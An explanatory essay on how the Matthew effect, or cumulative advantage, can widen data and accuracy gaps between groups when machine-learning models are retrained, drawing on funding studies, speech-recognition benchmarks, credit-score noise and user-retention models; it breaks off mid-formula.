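# The Matthew effect in machine learning: how unequal data can compound after a model is deployed

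## What the Matthew effect is and how it applies to learning systems

The Matthew effect, also called cumulative advantage, is a process in which having more of something leads to gaining even more of it. The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the name to describe how scientists give one another credit, and other researchers have since applied it to schooling, wealth and politics. In machine learning, data can accumulate this way. A computer derives a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote, and people who appear rarely in those examples may get a system that works badly for them. They may then use it less, and so supply fewer examples for the next version. Whether this happens, and whether the gap between groups then grows, depends on several conditions.

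### Credit in science

Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) relied heavily on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates repeatedly complained that famous scientists get too much credit, and unknown ones too little, for comparable work. They mainly had in mind joint papers by scientists of unequal fame and discoveries that two people had made independently. Merton found their testimony persuasive because they had themselves gained from the pattern. He took the name from a verse in Matthew's Gospel, in which everyone who already has will receive abundance, while "from him that hath not shall be taken away even that which he hath".

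Zuckerman contributed more to the article than its byline suggested. In *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988), Merton repeated an admission he had first made in 1973, that the article, which was itself about misallocated credit, should have carried both their names.

Merton also extended the idea from credit to resources. Centres with a record of excellence receive more research money, and their prestige attracts the more promising students. Six American universities produced 22 per cent of the doctorates in the physical and biological sciences, but 69 per cent of the PhDs who later became laureates. These figures are consistent with accumulating advantage, but they would look much the same if the six had just been good at picking able students.

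A usable definition has to separate those two explanations. A 2006 review by the sociologists DiPrete and Eirich, quoted in Rigney's *What Is the Matthew Effect?* (2010), describes cumulative advantage as a process in which "a favorable relative position becomes a resource that produces further relative gains". On this definition, the position itself must help produce the later gains. If talent alone produces both the early and the later success, the inequality is not cumulative advantage, even though it lasts.

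### A gap that persists, a gap that widens, and an absolute loss

The phrase "the rich get richer" can refer to several outcomes that call for different responses. Suppose group A has supplied 1,000 training examples and group B 100. The table shows four possible results of one more round.

| | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 10.0 |
| Persisting gap | 1,100 | 200 | 900 | 5.5 |
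| Widening gap, no absolute loss | 1,100 | 110 | 990 | 10.0 |
| Widening gap with absolute loss | 1,100 | 90 | 1,010 | 12.2 |
| Absolute loss, narrowing gap | 850 | 90 | 760 | 9.4 |

The row for a widening gap without loss follows Rigney's example of two savers who deposit $1,000 and $100 at 10 per cent interest. After ten years they hold $2,594 and $259. The difference has grown from $900 to $2,335, but the ratio is still ten to one. Rigney counts this as a relative Matthew effect because people spend dollars, not percentages. Someone who measures by ratio would call it a persisting gap, so a claim that a gap has widened is incomplete without the measure used. Counting training examples can also mislead, because the 101st example may improve a model far more than the 1,001st. These counts are a proxy for how often the system fails people, which is what they notice.

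Absolute loss is separate from the width of the gap. In the last row, A loses more than B, but B is still worse off than before. The Gospel verse describes an absolute loss. Merton's 1968 claim was milder, that the poor become relatively poorer. In his second article, he rejected the idea that inequality would grow without limit, writing that gaps widen "until dampened by countervailing processes". He suggested that these might include gifted young researchers leaving departments crowded with eminent elders, small universities putting all their money into one field and outbidding richer rivals there, and governments spreading grants widely on democratic grounds. He offered these examples as speculation because nobody had systematically studied such processes in science.

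### A test at a funding threshold

To show that advantage itself produces further advantage, researchers need to compare people who differ in luck and little else. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, found such people among recent PhDs applying to the Dutch research council for an early-career grant of €250,000. The council scores applicants and funds those above a strict cutoff. Applicants one or two places above the cutoff hardly differ from those one or two places below it, so later differences between them can reasonably be attributed to the grant. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

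Twenty-six per cent of the narrow winners later won a mid-career grant, against 10 per cent of the narrow losers. On average, the winners had collected €40,000 more in later research money than the losers after four years and €180,000 more after eight. Over the whole period they received more than twice as much as the losers, even without counting the first grant. No other pair of neighbouring ranks showed a comparable jump. The grant produced no visible jump in publications or citations, so it is hard to explain the winners' later success by better research.

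Part of the gap arose because fewer of the losers applied for the mid-career grant, 40 per cent against 59 per cent of the winners. Bol and colleagues ruled out the obvious reason, that the losers had left academia or the country. Among those who applied, 25 per cent of the losers and 44 per cent of the winners succeeded. These percentages imply that if the losers had applied as often as the winners, between a third and a half of the gap would have disappeared, depending on the success rate assumed for the extra applications. The rest could reflect reviewers' regard for past winners, or better proposals from the winners because the first grant had given them time to write.

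A much larger study also found the effect, with stronger evidence that it comes largely from past winners applying more often, not from reviewers favouring them. A team led by Vincent Traag analysed over 100,000 applications to 14 programmes in four countries, according to the Research on Research Institute's summary, *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*. Near the funding line, 20 per cent of funded applicants won later funding, against 18 per cent of the unfunded, a far smaller difference than in the Netherlands. The effect therefore looks real but modest, at least for people close to the line.

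The withdrawal is the part of this example that applies to machine learning. The Dutch applicants who fell just short stopped applying, although nobody had taken anything away from them, and a funder who looks only at the applications that arrive cannot easily notice who is missing.

### How a model learns from examples, and learns again

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the usual way to make decisions with one. A decision maker knows certain characteristics of each person, the features $x$, and wants to know an outcome $y$ that nobody can observe yet, such as whether the person will repay a loan. A computer uses past cases in which both are known to find a function $f$ that turns features into a prediction. A rule then turns the prediction into a decision, such as lending whenever the predicted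 chance of repayment exceeds a threshold.

Training is the search for that function. The search needs a score for mistakes, called the loss. In its simplest form the loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. A group's risk is the average loss that the model causes its members, so that under the simple score a risk of 0.08 means eight wrong predictions per hundred. Average-loss training, known in the technical literature as empirical risk minimisation, picks the function with the smallest average loss over the $n$ examples to hand:

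$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{loss}\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

If the examples come from two groups, the same average splits into two parts,

$$p_A\,\hat R_A(f) + p_B\,\hat R_B(f),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the groups' shares of the examples and $\hat R_A$ and $\hat R_B$ are the average losses on each group's own examples. B's errors count in proportion to the examples B has supplied, whatever B's share of the population may be.

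Deployment means using the trained model on new people. Retraining means running the search again later, on a dataset that includes cases gathered since deployment. This can create a feedback loop if the model's predictions affect which cases are gathered. For example, lenders see repayments only from people who got a loan, so a model's predictions affect which examples are used to train the next one. If a lender eventually learned whether every applicant would have repaid, including those it turned away, the new cases would be the same whatever the model had predicted, and retraining would only add information. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, call this an open-loop system with memory.

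### The argument for the loop

The case for a Matthew effect in machine learning rests on four premises.

1. Less data gives a group worse predictions.
2. Worse predictions make the group supply less data, or worse data.
3. The operator retrains the model on what comes in.
4. Nothing refills the group's data faster than it drains.

If all four hold, the group's predictions fall further behind with each round. Pagan and colleagues use speech recognition as an example. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa have worked less well for non-native speakers. If some of these speakers give up on the product, a larger share of later recordings comes from native speakers, and the next version fits native speakers even better. The operator may see nothing wrong, because the people with complaints have left. Press tests of real products found the accent gap, but the departures and the decline that follows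 them are a plausible continuation that those tests did not observe.

Each premise can fail. Scarce data may not hurt a group whose members resemble the majority in the respects that matter, because the model can learn what it needs from the majority's examples. Poor service may not reduce the supply of data if people cannot leave, as when a hospital or a welfare office runs the model. Researchers have formalized the link between service and data supply in models of user retention. Those who work on federated learning, in which several institutions train one shared model without handing over their data, also use the name Matthew effect for gaps between institutions. Whether a model is retrained, and on what data, depends on engineering practice. A company that never retrains its model, or retrains it only on recordings from a balanced panel of paid speakers, has no feedback loop, even if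 its product is unfair.

The premise about refilling applies Merton's point about countervailing processes to a new setting, but "drains" could refer to the number of examples or to their share of the data. Suppose A supplies 900 examples and B 100 in the first round, then A supplies 950 and B 50 in the second. If the operator throws old data away, B's examples halve and its share drops from 10 to 5 per cent. If the operator keeps everything, B's examples rise to 150, but its share still falls to 7.5 per cent. Average-loss training weights B by its share, so B can end up with more errors than before even though the operator holds more of its data.

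A group's lost data can be replaced through deliberate collection, public datasets, or new users who have not yet had a bad experience. A steady trickle of new users may be enough to keep the gap from widening, though not to close it. As the group shrinks, fewer people leave, until departures match arrivals and the group stays small and badly served.

### Three neighbouring ideas

A model can be biased without a feedback loop. If engineers gather their examples mostly from one group, the model may serve another group badly on its first day and just as badly five years later. To test for a loop, engineers can compare a frozen model with one retrained on incoming data over the same period. If the gap between groups grows only for the retrained model, a loop may well be the cause. If it grows for the frozen model too, the population has probably changed.

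Popularity bias in recommender systems is a closer example. A platform recommends songs that already have many plays, and those songs then collect more. This is a Matthew effect in Merton's broad sense, but the songs accumulate the advantage, and the listeners may be content. It creates unequal data between people only when the neglected songs have a distinct audience, whose tastes the platform then records less and less well.

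Finally, performative prediction is the general case in which a prediction changes what it predicts. A bank that judges a borrower risky may charge more interest, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Performative prediction doesn't require two groups or an initial shortage of data. Theorists look for a stable point, which is a model that doesn't change when its operator retrains it on the outcomes it helped cause. A model can be stable even while one group's risk stays several times another's. Pagan and colleagues argue that performative prediction is an umbrella term that hides differences between the ways a decision can feed back into the system.

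### Five routes for feedback, and what they do to bias

Their own classification has five types of feedback loop, based on which part of the system a decision changes. They tested it on 24 papers about feedback in automated decisions and could classify every case.

| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up next time | Applicants from a group with low admission rates stop applying to a college | Representation |
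| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | Historical |
| Feature | The recorded characteristics of the person | A repaid loan raises a credit score | Measurement |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | A high interest rate pushes a borrower into default | Measurement |
| Model | Which results enter the training data | Police record crime only where they patrol | Representation |

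Representation bias means that the data do not match the population. Measurement bias means that the records measure the real quantity less accurately for some people than for others. Historical bias means that the data are accurate but describe people whom earlier unfair decisions have changed.

The sampling and model loops reduce the amount of data a group supplies, and the feature and outcome loops reduce the quality of that data. The individual loop matters less here because it changes people rather than their presence in the dataset.

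Pagan and colleagues then simulated each loop on an imaginary platform with 1,000 users in two groups. The platform uses a user's past clicks to predict the chance that they will be interested in a particular item, recommends the item if that chance exceeds one half, and retrains after every round. In most runs, average interest in the item was 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2, on a scale from 0 to 1.

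In the sampling loop, users who got no recommendation left, and the makeup of the remaining users determined the odds that a replacement came from either group. Group 2 shrank from 504 users to 89, about 9 per cent of all users, in 10,000 steps and then stayed there. That looks like a textbook Matthew effect, but the researchers note that the groups began at almost equal size, so there was no initial shortage for the loop to amplify. The inequality in numbers grew out of a difference in interests.

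The feature loop had the opposite effect. In this run both groups were equally interested, but the platform's records understated group 2's interest by 0.2. New clicks corrected the records, and after 50,000 steps the understatement had almost disappeared. Without feedback, the bias would have remained. This result depends on the assumption that the new clicks gave accurate information about group 2. In the outcome loop the clicks were inaccurate, because a recommendation raised the chance of a click by 20 per cent and its absence lowered the chance by the same amount. Predictions drifted away from people's true interest and settled about 0.2 too high for group 1 and about 0.2 too low for group 2.

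Rigney likens Matthew effects to positive feedback loops, which amplify deviations and typically destabilise a system. Pagan and colleagues answer, in effect, that positive feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems, where effects are strictly proportional to causes. In nonlinear systems, saturation or some other limit can make a self-reinforcing process settle, as it did with the 89 users. For a data-poor group, the useful question is where the process settles and how long that takes.

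The remaining simulation, of the model loop, produced only a temporary gap between the groups. The platform started with an uninformative model and learned a user's response only if it had recommended the item to them. Its errors for group 1 soon approached zero, while those for group 2 stayed large for a long time. The gap eventually closed because noise in the click records put a few members of group 2 above the cut-off. The platform recommended the item to them, and their responses slowly supplied the missing information about the rest of the group, which the fourth premise rules out.

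## How a shortage of data becomes worse predictions

The argument for the loop starts from the premise that less data gives a group worse predictions. "Less data" usually means too few examples from the group, but a group with plenty of examples can also get poor predictions because it shares a model with a larger, different group, or because each member's record contains little information. The cause matters for a Matthew effect because more examples tend to narrow a gap that comes from scarcity, but may do nothing for a gap with either of the other causes.

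### Too few examples

Suppose a model has to learn one number for each group, such as the average pitch of its members' voices. If individuals vary around the average with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, an estimate from $n$ randomly chosen people typically misses the true average by about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Statisticians call this sampling error. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as much data. The table sets $\sigma$ to 1 and starts with 10,000 examples from group A and 100 from group B.

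| | A's examples | B's examples | A's error | B's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10,000 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| Both double | 20,000 | 200 | 0.007 | 0.071 | 0.064 |
| A doubles, B gains ten | 20,000 | 110 | 0.007 | 0.095 | 0.088 |
| A doubles, B stays put | 20,000 | 100 | 0.007 | 0.100 | 0.093 |
| A stays put, B halves | 10,000 | 50 | 0.010 | 0.141 | 0.131 |

When A's examples double and B gains only ten, A's lead in examples roughly doubles, but the gap in error narrows slightly. Even with unlimited data for A, the gap could not exceed 0.10 as long as B kept its 100 examples. A shortage of data therefore seriously widens the gap only if B loses examples.

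Real learning curves flatten too. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) further trained Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on different amounts of Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. They measured its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the speaker said. The rate was 44 per cent before this training and 48 per cent after one hour of it. It fell to 12.5 per cent after 50 hours, 10.9 after 100, 8.2 after 500, 7.7 after 1,000 and 7.1 after the full 1,400.

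If two groups both followed this curve, one with 50 hours of data and the other with 500, their error rates would differ by 4.3 percentage points. Doubling both groups' data would reduce the gap to about 3.3 points. The square-root rule is too optimistic here. It implies that going from 50 to 200 hours should halve the error to about 6.3 per cent, but Akera and colleagues measured 9.8 per cent.

Madden et al. (2025), in *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, found a similarly slow improvement. *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on handling emergency calls from Caribbean speakers, quotes their formula:

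$$\text{word error rate} = 158.06 \times M^{-0.255} \times D^{-0.269}$$

Here $M$ is the size of the model and $D$ is the amount of data. Doubling the data cuts the error by 17 per cent, compared with 29 per cent under the square-root rule, and halving the error takes about 13 times as much data. *TRIDENT* concludes that more data helps underrepresented varieties more than a larger model does. The difference is slight, since doubling the model's size cuts the error by 16 per cent. Madden et al. had only a little over 40 hours of annotated music, so the formula is weak evidence of how the error would change with thousands of hours.

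*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper that introduced Whisper, reports diminishing returns between 54,000 and 680,000 hours of recordings. It suggests that the models may have been too small or trained too briefly to benefit from so much data, or that there may have been few errors left that more data could remove. If the second explanation is right, well-served groups have little to gain from more data, and others can catch up.

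How well a group is supplied with data depends on more than the number of hours of recorded speech. In *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025), Whisper's error rate for Luganda fell from 99 per cent with one hour to 20 per cent with 200, while the rate for Ewe was still above 30 per cent after 100 hours. The rate for Kinyarwanda in the same benchmark was 32 per cent after 200 hours, more than three times what Akera and colleagues obtained with the same amount. Akera and colleagues used clean recordings of one speaker at a time, which probably explains part of the difference.

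### A shared model that has to compromise

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use the term representation disparity for a low average error combined with a high error for a small group. It can occur without any sampling error. In their simplest example, every user wants one of two answers, −1 or +1, the model must give everyone the same number $\theta$, and the loss is the squared distance between $\theta$ and the answer the user wanted.

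Suppose that 90 per cent of users are at −1 and 10 per cent at +1. Average-loss training then minimises

$$0.9(\theta+1)^2 + 0.1(\theta-1)^2,$$

which is smallest at $\theta = -0.8$. The majority's loss is 0.04 and the minority's is 3.24, or 81 times as much. The average is a respectable-looking 0.36. Collecting a million more users in the same proportions would change none of these figures.

Both groups' losses depend on the minority's share, $p_B$. The best single answer is $-1+2p_B$, which gives the majority a loss of $4p_B^2$ and the minority a loss of $4(1-p_B)^2$. When the minority's share falls from 10 to 5 per cent, its loss rises from 3.24 to 3.61, while the average loss falls from 0.36 to 0.19. An operator who watches only the average would conclude that the product had improved.

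This means compromise can drive a feedback loop more readily than scarcity can. In the earlier table, A's extra examples did not harm B, but in a shared model they pull the answer further towards A, even if B loses no examples. B's loss cannot rise above 4, however, which is its value when the model gives B no weight.

With some loss functions, any majority is enough to reach that limit. If the loss is the distance instead of its square, the best prediction is exactly −1 even when the majority is larger by only one user. A group with 49 per cent of the users would then have no influence on the result.

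Engineers can give the two groups equal weight, which moves the answer to 0 and makes both losses 1. This helps the minority a lot, but it raises the majority's loss from 0.04 to 1 and the average from 0.36 to 1. If the model can distinguish the groups and has enough capacity to give each its own answer, both losses fall to zero. Training a separate model for the minority has the same effect here, but in practice that model has only the minority's examples to learn from. Whether it predicts better than a shared model depends on how many examples there are and how different the groups are.

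*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of how language models handle rare information, argues that a shortage of data leads to worse predictions even in models with billions of adjustable numbers. A fact influences training roughly in proportion to how often it appears, and adjustments prompted by common material can overwrite those prompted by rare material. A model can also lower its average loss by guessing the typical answer. For example, it might guess that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant when the text is about a particular individual who was not. The survey also cites evidence that larger models lose less of this rare knowledge, so greater capacity seems to reduce the problem without removing it.

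### Thin and noisy records

Predictions can be worse for a group even when it has supplied many examples and would not benefit from a separate model. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found this in American credit scores, which lenders use to predict whether an applicant will repay. They used credit reports from 2009 to 2017 on 50 million anonymised consumers, along with income estimates, both from the credit bureau TransUnion. They estimated race and ethnicity from names and addresses.

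To measure accuracy, Blattner and Nelson had to know whether applicants defaulted, but rejected applicants had no mortgage to default on. They therefore used applicants' other borrowing, counting a default if the person fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years of applying. Among approved applicants, this measure correlated strongly with default on the mortgage itself.

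They then measured how well the score ranked people, using the area under the curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who repaid has a better score than a randomly chosen person who defaulted. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. It was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

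To find out why, Blattner and Nelson built their own scoring models from about 365,000 applicants, 23 per cent of them from minorities. Training a separate model for each group barely changed the gap in accuracy, and neither did giving the groups equal weight, so compromise between the groups was not the main cause. Cutting the majority's sample to the size of the minority's did not make predictions for the majority much worse, so a shortage of minority applicants was not the cause either.

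Thin credit files, past defaults and the mix of accounts together explained about half of the gap in accuracy. The score's area under the curve was 0.72 for people with only one or two accounts, against 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts, and about twice as likely to have a serious past default. Scores also rank people with such a default less accurately. The rest of the gap was concentrated among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suggest that less stable incomes may make a first default harder to predict. Records of payday loans, which ordinary credit files often miss, did not help close the gap.

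A noisy score can cost a good borrower a loan even if the score is right on average. In Blattner and Nelson's model of lending, a lender combines the score $s$ with the average creditworthiness $\mu$ of the applicant's group. With the score as the only information about the individual, the lender's estimate is

$$x = \frac{h\,s + h_0\,\mu}{h + h_0},$$

where $h$ is the score's precision (one divided by the variance of its noise) and $h_0$ is larger when members of the group differ less from one another. Take two applicants who both score 2, from groups with $\mu = 0$ and $h_0 = 1$, and a lender who approves anyone with an estimate above 0.8. If the first applicant's score has a precision of 1, the estimate is 1 and the lender approves the loan. Blattner and Nelson estimate that the noise has a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. At that level of noise the second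 applicant's estimate is only 0.34, and the lender refuses. The lender has sensibly put less trust in a less reliable score, and a good borrower has lost out. (With a cutoff below the group's average, the same noise would help weak applicants.)

To measure this in real mortgages, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how much lenders could tell about applicants from all their sources. They used regulators' periodic checks under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to serve poorer areas. Banks lend more just before a check, and the extra loans go to people they would otherwise have narrowly refused. If ten extra loans bring three extra defaults, these marginal borrowers default at a rate of 30 per cent. The more that rate exceeds the average borrower's, the better lenders are at telling risky applicants from safe ones.

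In the fitted model, lenders approved about 35 per cent of minority applicants and more than 50 per cent of others. Making minority applicants' scores as precise as everyone else's raised their approval rate by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the gap. The same change raised the approval rate for low-income applicants by only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores also revealed risky borrowers whom lenders had been approving by mistake. The often-repeated figure of "half" therefore applies to race and ethnicity, not income. It also comes from a calculation that assumes lenders know how noisy each group's scores are and competition removes all profit, and nobody has tried the change on real applicants.

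Speech data can also be noisy. Akera and colleagues trained Whisper on 270 hours of Kikuyu, a language of Kenya, and got an average word error rate of 30 per cent, far higher than the rate for Kinyarwanda with 50 hours. Among the recordings with the most errors, 39 per cent had a noisy or unclear reference transcript. The researchers scored Whisper against these transcripts, so in some cases it may have been marked wrong when it was right.

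### Gaps between accents in speech recognition

In the best-known measurement of unequal speech recognition, from 2020, Koenecke and colleagues found that five commercial systems had an average word error rate of 35 per cent for Black Americans and 19 per cent for white Americans (cited in Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025, *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*). Scott and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google and IBM in 2022. The average error was 15 per cent for white speakers, 20 per cent for African American speakers, 21 per cent for members of the Yakama, a Native American people in Washington State, and 23 per cent for Mexican American speakers. Everyone read from the same word list, so differences in vocabulary or grammar cannot explain the result. But each group had only four speakers, so one unusual voice could noticeably change an average.

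In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine. The most accurate model got 8.5 per cent of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8 per cent for white speakers. The gap was under 6 percentage points, compared with 16 in 2020, but the ratio was about three to one, compared with less than two to one in 2020. The recordings from the two years differ too much to establish a trend. The model with the smallest ratio between its highest and lowest group error rates was also the least accurate, with an error rate of 42 per cent for Black speakers.

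In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) looked for a trend by running 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on the same eight collections of accented English. They compared a standard American or southern British accent with the minority accent that had the most errors. The average gap in error rates ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26, for Vietnamese-accented English. The gap shrank by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight collections, and in one of those it grew again with the latest releases. In the most extreme case, a later system's error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher than an earlier system's.

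This is good evidence that gaps can persist while the technology improves, but weaker evidence that they never shrink. Sixteen systems are too few to detect a modest decline, and picking the worst accent in each collection makes the gaps look larger than they are for a typical minority accent. The systems also came from different developers with different aims. For example, the 65-point jump came with a Meta system designed to cover a very large number of languages. We therefore can't tell from this sequence whether any one company's retraining made things worse.

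These comparisons also don't prove that a shortage of data caused the gaps. Training on Patois offers more direct evidence. *TRIDENT* reports that it cut the error rate from 89 per cent with a large Whisper model to 30 per cent with a smaller one. But this training both supplies the missing examples and gives the group its own model, which doesn't have to compromise between groups, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the added data alone.

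Metzger and colleagues attribute much of the problem to how developers test their systems. Of 61 evaluations in the developers' technical reports, only 12 used data chosen with accents in mind. A developer who tests mainly on speakers of standard American English will notice if a new version gets worse for them, but may miss a much larger decline for others.

Some errors have little to do with how many examples a group supplied. Ginjala and colleagues found that one of the largest Whisper models had an error rate of 19 per cent on Indian-accented English, compared with 13 per cent for a medium-sized version. Half of the larger model's errors were words that nobody had said, including phrases repeated in a loop.

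### When a data-poor group does well

Canadian English is a likely exception to the first premise. Canada has far fewer people than the United States, and American accents dominate Common Voice, a large public collection of recordings. Yet in Ginjala and colleagues' tests on Common Voice, the model with the most even results across accents had an error rate of 4.6 per cent for Canadian speakers, close to its best for any accent, compared with 7.8 per cent for Indian speakers. This is probably because most Canadian accents closely resemble American ones, but that is an inference, since the researchers did not count the Canadian recordings in each model's training data.

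In the earlier example, the minority's loss depends heavily on how closely it resembles the majority. If the minority stays at 10 per cent of the data but moves from +1 to −0.9, close to the majority at −1, the shared answer becomes −0.99 and the minority's loss drops from 3.24 to 0.0081. At this share, its loss is $(0.9d)^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the groups, so halving the distance cuts the loss by three quarters.

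Data from a similar, larger group can give a small group a better estimate than its own data does. In the earlier example of a group with 100 examples beside one with 10,000, with $\sigma$ equal to 1, an estimate from the small group's own examples has an expected squared error of $1/100 = 0.01$. Using the large group's estimate instead gives an error of $d^2 + 0.0001$, where $d$ is the distance between the groups' true averages. If the averages are 0.05 apart, the error is 0.0026, about a quarter of the error from the small group's own data. If they are 0.5 apart, it is about 0.25, or 25 times as large as the error from its own data. The two estimates are equally accurate when the averages are about 0.1 apart, and this distance shrinks as the small group gathers more data. Data from one language can improve predictions for a related language in the same way.

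Thin records can make predictions less accurate for one group even when the same rule suits both groups. In Blattner and Nelson's data, the separate models for minority and majority applicants used similar variables in similar ways, so a rule learned from one group should have suited the other. The scores were still less accurate for minority applicants, because even the right rule cannot make up for missing payment history.

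## How badly served users drop out of the data

The second premise of the argument for the loop is that people who get worse predictions supply less data, or worse data. High error rates cannot start a loop unless they change what people do. A dissatisfied user may leave, give up on a task, or carry on but speak differently, and each reaction has a different effect on the next training set. The mathematics of users leaving is well developed, but there is much less evidence that they actually leave.

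### Arrivals, departures and long-run size

Hashimoto and colleagues describe a product that its operator retrains in rounds. In each round the operator trains one model on the current users, the users experience its errors, and some of them leave. New users then join and the operator trains again. If a group has $\lambda$ users and a risk of $R$, its size in the next round is

$$\lambda_{\text{next}} = \lambda\,\nu(R) + b.$$

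Here $\nu(R)$ is the retention rate, which falls as risk rises, and $b$ is the number of newcomers per round, which is fixed in the model.

Suppose a group has 5,000 users, a retention rate of 0.8 and 1,000 newcomers per round. It loses 1,000 users and gains 1,000, so its size stays the same. With a fixed retention rate, any group ends up at the size where departures equal arrivals:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{b}{1-\nu}.$$

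A second group with the same number of arrivals and a retention rate of 0.9 settles at 10,000 users. The badly served group therefore ends up half the size of the other, whatever sizes they started with, but it doesn't die out.

The ratio is two to one because 20 per cent of one group leaves each round, compared with 10 per cent of the other. Small differences in retention therefore matter most in products that people rarely abandon. Retention rates of 0.95 and 0.92 lead to 20,000 and 12,500 users, while rates of 0.50 and 0.47 lead to 2,000 and about 1,890.

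In the process described so far, the gap stops growing once both groups reach their long-run sizes. In the retention loop, however, a group's size also affects its retention. As the group's share of users falls, its risk rises and more of its members leave, which lowers its long-run size too.

It is a strong assumption that new users arrive at a fixed rate. If disappointed users warn their friends, fewer newcomers from the group will arrive and the group will shrink further. An advertising campaign aimed at the group would have the opposite effect.

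### When a small imbalance grows

A fixed point is a set of group sizes that another round leaves unchanged. It is stable if the sizes return to it after a small disturbance, and unstable if the disturbance grows. Because the number of users always fluctuates a little, a product will not stay at an unstable fixed point for long, even if it serves everyone equally well there.

Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this with their two groups at −1 and +1, again with the squared loss. Suppose 1,000 people from each group arrive per round, and a group with risk $R$ keeps a fraction $e^{-R}$ of its users. If the groups are equal in size, the best shared answer is 0 and both groups have a risk of 1, so about 37 per cent of users stay each round. This gives a fair fixed point with 1,582 members in each group.

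Now suppose the group at −1 happens to have a share of 52 per cent. The best answer moves to −0.04. The larger group's risk falls to 0.92 and the smaller group's rises to 1.08, so 39.8 per cent of the larger group stays, compared with 33.9 per cent of the smaller. After 1,000 newcomers join each group, the larger group's share is 52.2 per cent.

To see how fast the imbalance grows, write the larger group's share as $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ and the total number of users as $N$. The groups then differ by $2\varepsilon N$ users. For small $\varepsilon$, the risks are about $1-4\varepsilon$ and $1+4\varepsilon$, so the retention rates are about $e^{-1}(1+4\varepsilon)$ and $e^{-1}(1-4\varepsilon)$. The arrivals are equal and cancel out, which leaves a difference in the next round of

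$$e^{-1}\,(2\varepsilon N + 4\varepsilon N) = \frac{3}{e}\times 2\varepsilon N.$$

The imbalance therefore grows by a factor of $3/e$, or about 1.10, per round and doubles roughly every seven rounds. If both groups had the same retention rate, the factor would be $1/e$ and the imbalance would shrink quickly. The remaining $2/e$ comes from the difference in retention that the imbalance creates.

In this example the process continues until the model serves only the larger group. The smaller group's risk approaches 4, and its size falls from 1,582 to about 1,019 users, nearly all of them newcomers. The larger group's risk approaches zero, so almost nobody leaves it and it gains about 1,000 users every round. The smaller group never disappears, but the gap widens without limit. No real product could grow forever, so the direction of change matters more than the final sizes.

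A different retention function can reverse the result. If the retention rate is $e^{-cR}$, where a larger $c$ means users leave more quickly, the same steps give a growth factor of $e^{-c}(1+2c)$. The table compares three values of $c$, each with 1,000 arrivals per group.

| | $c=0.5$ | $c=1$ | $c=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention rate when the groups are equal | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Users per group when equal | 2,541 | 1,582 | 1,287 |
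| Newcomers as a share of users | 39% | 63% | 78% |
| Growth factor of a small imbalance | 1.21 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| A 52% share becomes | 52.4% | 52.2% | 51.8% |

Balance returns when users are least patient because newcomers replace the old users before the imbalance can build on itself. At $c=1.5$, newcomers make up more than three quarters of the users, and they arrive in equal numbers however the last model treated people. When users are more patient, each round inherits more of the previous round's imbalance. The growth factor is above 1 for every value of $c$ between 0 and about 1.26.

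Even a stable balance recovers only from small disturbances. If $c$ stays at 1.5 but one group starts with 4,000 users and the other with 1,000, the smaller group's share falls from 20 per cent to 19.8, then to 19.3, and keeps falling, even though equal numbers of new users still arrive from each group. With the same users and training method, two groups that start equal stay equal, while a group that starts far behind falls further behind. This closely fits the definition of cumulative advantage, because the starting position produces the later gains.

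Hashimoto and colleagues also give a general condition. For $k$ groups of equal size and equal risk, the fair fixed point is unstable if

$$\rho_{\max}\!\left(\nabla L\,H^{-1}\nabla L^{\top}\right) > \frac{k\,(1-\nu)}{-\nu'}.$$

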